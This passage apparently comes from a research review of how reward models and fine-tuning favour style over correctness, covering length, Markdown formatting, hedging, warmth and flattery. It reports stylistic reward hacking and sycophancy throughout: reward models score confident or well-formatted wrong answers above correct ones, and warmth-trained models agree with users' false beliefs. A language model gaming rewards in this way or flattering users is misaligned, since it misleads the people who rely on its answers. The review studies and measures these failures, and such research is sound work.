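Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human voters using existing preference data, and did not show people these pairs. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In about 170,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239 words. The prompts and answers differed between the two datasets, so the larger gap is only weak evidence that length affects GPT-4's choices more than people's.

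A reward model can acquire such a bias from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer containing a list from the training data, and the resulting model preferred lists in 51% of pairs. When they added pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, this rose to 77.5%.

Reward models also respond to which language model's writing an answer resembles. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models.

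### When style competes with correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can outweigh an error, using 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a correct (or, for safety, appropriate) answer and a wrong one, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers the three in which both answers have the same style. "Hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted, and "easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct answer is.

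Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 89.0% accuracy on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. On hard comparisons, its accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it usually scored the better-presented wrong answer higher than the correct one.

The mathematics figure may overstate the effect of style. GPT-4o wrote the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, and the summaries averaged 319 tokens, compared with 720 for the Markdown versions. A summary can omit working that a careful marker would want to see, so a hard comparison may be between a correct answer with missing steps and a wrong answer with all its steps.

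Later reward models do much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports hard accuracy between 54.8% and 93.5% for a new series of models. Two of them, built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base as the 2024 leader, score 86.5% and 93.5%. The training data appears to matter more than the date, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on an older Skywork dataset reached only 42.4% in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

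*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. It does not vary style separately, so it measures how well models recognise good answers but not whether an attractive style raises their scores for bad ones. The leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% overall and 77.6% in mathematics. For 102 of the prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", several answers are equally valid, and a reward model gets credit if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. A similar test with the same answer written in several styles would compare the reward for style with the reward for correctness.

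### Warmth and flattery

There is less evidence on warmth, because most audits test either isolated markers of it or agreement with the user. The open models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied in whether they favoured exclamation marks and affirmative tone, while GPT-4 Turbo favoured both in more than 80% of pairs. Human voters seem to like exclamation marks slightly, since these appeared in 18.5% of the answers they preferred and 15.8% of those they rejected. However, a review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, cites research in which readers preferred less human-like answers in many settings.

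Puri and Prakash come closest to a direct test. They generated 1,000 pairs of medically sound answers, one politer than the other, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B preferred the politer answer in only 40% of them. The politer answers also tended to be less specific, so the reward model may have been penalising the missing detail. In one example about headaches, the politer answer omits caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes.

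To test for flattery, Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and paired two answers to each, one more agreeable than the other. Annotators preferred the more agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. Three commercial chat models acting as judges preferred it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. A developer who replaces human annotators with such judges could therefore add a preference for flattery that the annotators did not have.

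Rewarding agreement with the user can reduce accuracy when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues took factual and reasoning questions on which each reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did so in 31%, even though formatting has little effect on its judgements on RM-Bench. These figures are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' findings.

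### Hedging, confidence and vagueness

Some audits find that reward models prefer confident answers, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* finds that they prefer vague ones. These results are compatible because an answer can be vague without expressing doubt.

| | Direct | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | The capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila. | I'm not sure, but I think the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila. |
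| Vague | Vanuatu's capital is a centre of government, trade and culture. | I'm not sure, but I think Vanuatu's capital is a centre of government, trade and culture. |

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested the OpenAssistant reward model on 183 question-and-answer pairs about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements gives the plain one a 99.7% chance of being preferred. The human data used to train the model showed a much weaker preference against hedging, with hedges in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the annotators disliked doubt but did not reward extra certainty.

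*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added numerical confidence scores to existing answers and found that reward models favoured high scores. Fein and colleagues tested complete answers to questions from four benchmarks, with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the answers in this order:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

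All five reward models broke the last part of this order by scoring a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average, because they then scored a direct wrong answer above it more often. A chat model trained on such scores would be rewarded for leaving out hedges, whether or not its answer was correct.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the rows of the table instead. They define vagueness as making many non-specific claims rather than a few specific ones, and their instructions to GPT-4o do not mention uncertainty. The reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs. In more than half of pairs, they disagreed with the majority of three expert annotators, who were the researchers themselves. Formatting may explain part of this, because the same reward models strongly favoured lists and the vague answer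 in the published example is laid out as a series of labelled topics.

For short factual answers, the bias is against hedging. It is weaker in longer advice, and training can change it. Puri and Prakash counted hedging words in 799 pairs of advice and found a correlation of only 0.07 between extra hedging and extra reward in the original Skywork model. As a control in a study of reward models trained on harmful advice, they then trained a copy on the 1,000 medical pairs described above, with the politer answer marked as preferred. The politer answers happened to contain 37% more hedging words, and the correlation rose to 0.26. They were also 29% longer, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark where the other answer had none, so the model could have learned from these differences as well as from the hedging.

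### From a biased score to a damaged model

A high audit score does not guarantee a good chat model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that performance can drop sharply when the reward model and the chat model come from different families, even if the reward model scores well. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and later performance in mathematics, code and safety, but this is based on only four reward models and is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

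A severe style bias can leave accuracy unchanged, as in the theory section's worked example, which combined a large reward for warmth with a small one for correctness. On pairs like those in RM-Bench, that combined reward would always score the correct answer higher when both answers had the same style. It would always score it lower when the wrong answer was warm and the correct one plain, so its hard accuracy would be 0%. The effect on the chat model's accuracy depends on how often that model itself produces each kind of answer, which an audit based on GPT-4o's rewrites does not measure.

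The relevant comparisons can also change during training. If a chat model soon learns to format every answer, the reward model no longer has to compare plain correct answers with formatted wrong ones, and normal accuracy becomes the better guide. Similarly, Liu and colleagues used normal accuracy for code because language models already write code answers in a consistent style.

Reward models should sometimes prefer a particular style. An extra step can make a proof easier to check, and a warm answer may serve a frightened patient better than a curt one. Fein and colleagues therefore allow reward models some preference for length, provided it does not make them choose a wrong answer over a correct one.

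## Training experiments on length and format

Experiments on language models can show how longer or more heavily formatted answers affect accuracy. The effect of length depends largely on where the extra text goes. Many current models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. Longer reasoning often helps, while a longer final answer gives the model more chances to be wrong. Several of the experiments below don't separate reasoning length from answer length.

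### How much of the reward is length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF in three settings. WebGPT has general questions with long answers that people compared. Stack has technical questions from StackExchange, with upvotes used as preferences. RLCD has conversations with machine-generated preferences. Average answer length rose from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

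To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin:

$$\text{non-length share} = \frac{\sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)}{\bar r^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r^{\,\text{before}}}$$

Here *w<sub>b</sub>* is the share of answers in bin *b*. The result would be zero if a model raised its reward only by moving its answers into longer bins. The result was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the old and new answers hardly overlapped in length. It was 15% with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The Stack figure may be higher because its answers were already near the length limit.

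They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer of exactly the target length *L* scores 1, and an answer half that length scores 0.5. The targets ranged from 120 to 250 tokens. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models then compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's answers.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
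|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length reward without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement in win rate (the share of comparisons a model wins). But the annotators were judging more than length, since on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight SFT answers was longer on average than the length-trained model's answer and still did worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from repeating itself, so it had to add description to reach the target length.

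This is good evidence of stylistic reward hacking, but it doesn't show that the hacking reduced accuracy. The experiments measured rewards and simulated preferences. They included no mathematics or coding tests and didn't check whether the technical answers on Stack were right.

### Longer answers and factual precision

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, varied only the requested length. GPT-4o wrote about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in roughly 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker split each answer into single facts and looked them up on Wikipedia, then searched Google for any that Wikipedia didn't support. Precision, the share of facts that were supported, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 for the biographies, and from 98.1% to 96.9% for the other subjects.

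If the number of facts grows in proportion to the words, this four-point fall means that a 500-word biography contains between eight and nine times as many errors as a 100-word one. The checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of facts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but its mistakes could produce the trend only if they were more common in longer answers.

The more likely explanation for the drop in precision is that GPT-4o starts with facts it can recall reliably and then moves to ones it recalls less reliably. Precision dropped more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. Early errors don't seem to cause many later ones. When Zhao and colleagues put false details into the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue, the precision of the remaining sentences was 91.2%, against 90.8% after the original opening.

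Training can change this relationship. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning to reason before answering factual questions. For a final answer with *T* claims, of which a web search supports *F*, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

The reward has three terms, for precision, detail and relevance. The relevance term adds μ if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's. Badly formatted output gets −1. The reasoning doesn't count towards *F* or *T*, so this tests the final answer's content. With λ at 0.1, going from 29 supported claims to 44 adds about 0.04 to the reward, as much as raising precision by four percentage points.

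| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, some detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance, some detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision, relevance, much detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

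The model trained with a heavy weight on detail made 88% more supported claims than the original, and its precision was 22 points higher. But GPT-4o, as judge, preferred its answers only 45.7% of the time because padding had lowered their quality.

The comparison with the original model mixes the effect of rewarding detail with the large benefit of rewarding precision. Compared with the model trained only for precision and relevance, the model with the heavy detail weight scored 1.1 points lower on precision and 8.7 points lower on win rate. Its longer answers contained 17.0 unsupported claims each, up from 10.8, although the percentage of claims that were unsupported barely changed.

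Without the relevance term, a small reward for detail even raised precision, because the model added general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early run, Chen and colleagues asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. GPT-4o, by contrast, had been asked to keep to one subject and ran short of facts it could state reliably. A model that can leave the subject has many more such facts to add, so its precision can stay high while its answers get worse.

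### Forcing brevity

If long answers contain more errors, short ones might be more accurate. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that asking large models for brief answers raised their accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5%, while small models lost 3.1 points. When asked for only the answer, with no working, the large models scored 61.7%.

These figures come from 115 problems out of 1,485, chosen because small models had beaten large ones on them. Since the large models had done badly on these problems under the old prompt, almost any change of prompt might help. The grading is also suspect. In three of the five benchmarks, all multiple-choice, only the brief prompt asked for an option's letter, and the grader marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a choice. A 512-token limit could also cut off long answers.

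The pattern across benchmarks fits this suspicion. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, brevity cut the gap between small and large models from 71.4 points to 18.8. On BoolQ, where the ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", the gap barely changed, going from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim checked 200 random answers and found that the grader had read 98.5% correctly, but reading errors would be concentrated in the problems where large models seemed to fail. The GSM8K result is harder to dismiss, since both prompts asked for a worked solution and the large models went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 ahead, though that comparison covers just 13 problems.

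In coding, however, a brevity rule lowered scores on one evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to the company's programming assistant in April 2026, that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as running a command or editing a file) and 100 words in the final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. Broader tests then found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored 3% lower on one evaluation with the instruction, and Anthropic removed it after four days. The words between tool calls may include planning, so the rule could have shortened the model's working as well as its final reply.

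Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut off a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model partway through MATH500 problems and made it answer immediately. With the first three-quarters of its reasoning, it still solved over 90% of the problems it had solved before. With half, it solved about three-quarters of them, and with a quarter, nearly half. Some answers that had been wrong became right, so the later reasoning had sometimes introduced errors. The researchers then trained models to stop sooner by giving a bonus for short reasoning only when the answer was correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter model became 4.6% more accurate on Olympiad problems while its output shrank by 46.3%.

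Rewarding longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested a reward from earlier work that adds a bonus proportional to length to the reward for correctness. By training step 54, 52.9% of responses had reached the length limit, many of them before giving an answer, and accuracy had fallen sharply. Because the length limit caused this drop, the result doesn't show that the model had become worse at mathematics.

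### Requiring a format

Software that uses a model's answers often needs them in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. If a model scores lower when it must use such a format, its reasoning may be worse or the grader may have been unable to read its answer. The better studies distinguish between these two causes.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. When the grader couldn't parse a response, it searched the text for an answer. On MATH500 it still missed correct answers in unusual markup, so they had a language model judge those answers instead, which reduced the measured loss of accuracy but didn't remove it. In the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points across mathematics, science and logic. Enforcing the format,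 by blocking every token that would break its grammar, lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy on average from the request alone.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared prompts on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. One was a short request to think step by step, and another was a long JSON template. A third, included as a control, asked for the same details as the template but in ordinary prose.

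| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Every completed response could be parsed, so formatting errors don't explain the drops. Haiku's score fell mainly because the template used up the token limit. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with four times the limit and no truncated answers, which suggests its reasoning got worse. On the much easier GSM8K, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. When the models reasoned freely before filling in the template, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini about 87%.

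The two studies seem to disagree about Haiku, which lost no accuracy under JSON in Lee and colleagues' tests. This is probably because Fan's template required a summary of the problem, the known values, an approach and a check on each step, which made the responses long enough to hit the limit.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) disagrees more directly, attributing the loss to enforcing a format rather than requesting it. On 200 GSM8K problems, asking three models for JSON had a small or beneficial effect. Enforcing the grammar lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K is an easy benchmark, which can explain why the request had little effect, since Fan also found little effect there. The average enforcement loss of 1.6 points in *The Format Tax* covers only the open-weight models and does not show how widely the losses vary. OpenAI's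 gpt-5.4-nano lost 2.7 points on MATH500 when asked for XML and 59.4 when the grammar was enforced.

All of these experiments used prompting. They show that a layout can interfere with reasoning when a model has to produce both at once. A model trained to use headings more often can still omit them on a hard problem, so training could reduce accuracy much less than these prompts did.

### Rewarding format and language in training

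Xin and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve at mathematics if training never checked whether its answers were correct. One reward gave 1 for an answer in the right mathematical format and 0 otherwise. Another added a bonus for length, counting the reasoning, that was highest at half the length limit and shrank for shorter or longer responses.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on three mathematics tests |
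|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.6% |
| Format | 51.6% |
| Format and moderate length | 56.8% |
| Correct answers | 53.0% |

The format reward didn't lower programming scores either. On HumanEval Plus, a stricter version of HumanEval, the score rose from 52.4% to 62.2%, although all the training problems were mathematical. Other model families gained less. A Llama model's mathematics score rose from 18.7% to 30.4% with the format reward, compared with 38.7% with a reward for correct answers.

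Much of the Qwen model's gain may come from better formatting. In a separate run on MATH500, the format reward raised the share of properly formatted answers from 87.3% to 96.3%, and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. If badly formatted answers always count as wrong, 70.7% of the well-formatted answers were correct before training and 72.8% after. The same calculation gives 77.9% for the model rewarded for correct answers, so that model improved in more than formatting. In another test, Xin and colleagues ran each model 64 times on every MATH500 problem. The original and the format-trained model each solved 94.0% of the problems at least once, which suggests that the model learned no new mathematics from the format reward.

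In the same experiment, supervised fine-tuning on worked reference solutions reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 51.3%, while correct formatting rose slightly to 88.7%. Fine-tuning on the model's own well-formatted answers raised accuracy to 71.3%. Both methods taught the format, so the harm must have come from something else in the reference solutions, perhaps a way of working that didn't suit the model.

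The cleanest test of a pure style reward comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, its models tended to mix English and Chinese in their reasoning, which made it hard to read. The company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

This reward concerns only style, because the choice of language doesn't change a model's claims. It is also a simple count that leaves little room for hidden biases, unlike the learned helpfulness reward under which DeepSeek saw a programming score fall. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. Language mixing grew worse during training without the reward, while adding it kept the language consistent, with steady mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores.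 DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the reasoning readable. The test covered one small model, and the reward applied to the reasoning, where a constraint seems more likely to affect the result than in the final answer.

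## Training experiments on warmth

In 2026, two research groups trained language models on warm conversations from the same public dataset, and in both studies the models generally became less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the loss to the warmth, but Shi and colleagues attribute it to the conversations themselves, because models they trained on the same material without changing its tone lost about as much accuracy, or more.

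Both groups mainly used supervised fine-tuning, so no reward favoured the warm answers. Their results show what can happen when a model learns to be warm, but they are weaker evidence about stylistic reward hacking, because a model that learns warmth from a reward trains on its own answers and may change in other ways.

### Training five models to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users donated. They sampled equally from six types of request, such as factual, creative and technical, so that the models would not learn warmth for only one type. This gave 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote the replies to be warmer, adding empathy, informal wording and validation of the user's feelings.

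The researchers fine-tuned five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. For the four open models they used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They tested each model after two passes through the data, when its warmth was no longer rising quickly.

Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth score compares the probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigns to a text after openings such as "My friend said" and after openings such as "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues later checked this score against human ratings of empathy. It matched the human ratings on 51% of pairs when the two replies had similar lengths, but on only 12% when the alternative was a short neutral reply. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the outputs, and the raters found the fine-tuned models warmer. This suggests that the training worked,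 but the score is a poor guide to how much warmer each model became.

The test questions came from MedQA, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA (500 each) and from a set of 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the medical exam questions as conversation, so "A 15-year-old boy" might become "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

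| Test | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |
| Average, adjusted for model and test | 7.43 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so these rises were large in relative terms, averaging 60.3%.

### Sad users and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence to each question that expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model or the importance of the answer. In other versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the claim, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees with it.

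| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase in error rates for warm models, 10 to 30 points. None of the four test averages reaches 10 points, and the averages in the table above pass 10 only when the user is sad or mistaken. The abstract's range seems to describe the worst combinations of model, test and context. For an ordinary question, 7.43 points is the better estimate of the average effect. The models also differed widely. On the chart of losses by context, the axis labels go up to 6 points for GPT-4o and 25 for Qwen-32b.

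Learning to agree with people can explain only part of the warm models' extra errors. Most of the accuracy gap in the table was present even when the user expressed no belief, and a false belief added only about four points. Errors rose most on MedQA, where the user mostly describes symptoms and gives the model little to agree with.

### Mathematics, length and cold answers

The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. They also kept their scores on GSM8K and MMLU, apart from Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. So the errors mostly did not come from a loss of mathematical ability or general knowledge. Since MMLU is multiple-choice, the models may still have known the facts but used them less reliably in conversation. Researchers could check this by testing whether few-shot examples help the models answer the failed questions correctly.

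Answer length explains little of the gap in error rates between the warm and original models. Warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models. Error rates were 0.32 points lower for every additional 100 characters, so the difference in length would account for about half a point. Ibrahim and colleagues still found a gap of 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

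As their main control, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in the "cold" style described in the first section. If the conversations harmed accuracy regardless of tone, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Instead, their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

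The cold control has two weaknesses. First, cold training was unstable on GPT-4o, so the researchers used a lower learning-rate multiplier (0.1, against 0.25 for the warm version). The cold GPT-4o may therefore have changed less than the warm one, but the two open models were trained with the same settings for both versions. Second, cold training made Llama-70b slightly more accurate than the original, so comparing warm with cold overstates the harm from warmth in that model.

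The same three models also lost accuracy when a system prompt told them to be warm, without fine-tuning. These losses were smaller and less consistent, but they reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user held a false belief. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so forgetting cannot explain these losses.

### The same conversations without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters each: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They trained one copy of each model on warm rewrites of the replies, another on the original replies (the "no-tone" control), and a third on replies whose tone depended on the subject. They then ran 11 tests covering mathematics, code, factual recall, medicine, safety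 and empathy.

The no-tone control training, which used the original replies, often did as much harm as the warm training, or more. Llama scored 39% on GSM8K before training, 25% after no-tone training and 41% after warm training. The DeepSeek model fell from 82% to 55% after no-tone training and to 59% after warm training. Qwen3 hardly changed on GSM8K, but both kinds of training cut its HumanEval score from 76% to 63%.

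The first section split a total loss into a part due to the data and a part due to the style. The following results apply that formula to the published scores, averaged over the three models. They are in percentage points, and a negative number is a gain.

| Test | Total loss after warm training | Due to the data | Due to warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.0 | 13.3 | −5.3 |
| HumanEval | 2.0 | 4.7 | −2.7 |
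| TruthfulQA | 5.7 | 7.0 | −1.3 |
| TriviaQA | 6.7 | 7.0 | −0.3 |
| MedQA | 5.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

The total losses on the last three tests are similar in size to those that Ibrahim and colleagues found, so the two studies disagree mainly about the cause. These losses are averages, and results varied between models. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 scored four points below their no-tone versions, while the warm DeepSeek model scored nine points above its no-tone version.

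Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to distribution shift, because ShareGPT consists of long conversations and most of the tests use single questions. Fine-tuning can do severe harm without changing a model's tone. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on other tasks cut a small model's reasoning accuracy from 63.8% to 8.3%. But the no-tone control doesn't show which property of the conversations caused the damage. The replies came from early versions of ChatGPT, and a newer model could become less accurate by imitating them, even on tests that resemble the conversations.

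The GSM8K results are also hard to interpret, because 39% is very low for this Llama model. Shi and colleagues' example prompt requires a JSON object containing only the final number, which leaves the model little room to write out its steps. When they gave the original model a long system prompt about warmth, it scored 64.6%, so it could solve many of the problems it had failed. The changes from 39% to 25% or 41% may therefore reflect how many steps the model wrote out. The DeepSeek model normally reasons at length before answering, and training it to imitate replies without such reasoning may have taught it to stop.

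### Why the two controls disagree

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Cold rewrites by GPT-4o | Original ChatGPT replies |
| Models with a control | Qwen-32b, Llama-70b, GPT-4o | Three models of about 8 billion parameters |
| Training data | 1,617 conversations, used twice | 15,870 conversations, used once |
| Main accuracy tests | Free text, graded by GPT-4o | Mostly multiple choice or exact match |
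| Effect of the control on accuracy | Little change, or a gain | Mostly a loss |

Model size is one likely reason. Both groups trained Llama-3.1-8B, but Ibrahim and colleagues made no cold version of it. Llama-3.1-8B was also their only model whose MMLU score fell, which suggests that fine-tuning itself does more harm to small models. Shi and colleagues also trained their models on about five times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate used for the open models in the other study, so their models had more opportunity to lose earlier abilities.

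The controls also isolate different effects, since only the cold one includes a rewriting step. If GPT-4o corrected mistakes in the original replies or organised them better, comparing its warm rewrites with the originals could have hidden some of the harm caused by warmth.

Finally, the two groups' tests may detect different kinds of error. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well on multiple-choice questions, so Shi and colleagues don't contradict that result when they find little effect of warmth on multiple-choice versions of MedQA and TruthfulQA. Exact matching can penalise a correct answer for its wording, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge for TriviaQA. In their free-text grading, Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals from three of their four tests, so a model that started answering difficult questions it used to decline could appear less accurate.

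Both explanations could be correct. Heavy training on these conversations, whatever their tone, may make small models less accurate, and warmth may cause additional errors in free conversation, especially when the user is mistaken. The results from the cold control and the warm system prompts suggest that warmth has an effect, but the no-tone control shows that simply comparing a model before and after training can greatly exaggerate it.

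### An experiment that would decide between them

A better experiment would add a neutral paraphrase, in which GPT-4o rewrites each reply without changing its tone. Researchers could then train copies of the same model on the original, paraphrased, warm and cold replies, with identical settings, and split the loss from warm training into three parts:

$$\Phi_{\text{before}}-\Phi_{\text{warm}} = \underbrace{(\Phi_{\text{before}}-\Phi_{\text{original}})}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{(\Phi_{\text{original}}-\Phi_{\text{paraphrase}})}_{\text{rewriting}} + \underbrace{(\Phi_{\text{paraphrase}}-\Phi_{\text{warm}})}_{\text{warmth}}$$

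The last term should be close to zero on every test if Shi and colleagues are right, but clearly positive on free-text questions, even for large models, if Ibrahim and colleagues are. If accuracy fell only when the user stated a false belief, that would suggest the cause was the model's agreement with the user.

The experiment would need models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, several training runs for each version, and the same questions in both free-text and multiple-choice form. It would need about 3,700 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference when accuracy is around 70%, or fewer if researchers compare the models question by question. The 500 questions that both groups took from TriviaQA are too few to reliably detect a difference of this size in a single model.

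### Choosing the tone by subject

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled their tests more closely. Every reply was warm in one version, while in the other the tone depended on the source of the question.

| Tone | Subjects | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Mathematics, logic, law | 39.6% |
| Firm | Questions that invite sycophancy | 14.6% |
| Professional | Medicine, safety | 29.1% |
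| Warm | Mental health | 16.7% |

Both versions did much less damage than the ShareGPT data. With warm replies throughout, GSM8K scores fell by 1 point for Llama and 4 for Qwen3, and did not fall for the DeepSeek model. Shi and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to the closer match between training and testing. That is plausible for GSM8K, since the dataset included 900 examples from its training questions. But losses were also smaller on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and the dataset included no examples from either. The dataset also had less than a third as many examples as the ShareGPT data, so the models had about 150 training updates instead of about 500. This lighter training could explain much of the improvement. Shi and colleagues also had no version of this dataset without a tone, which they would have needed to separate the effect of warmth.

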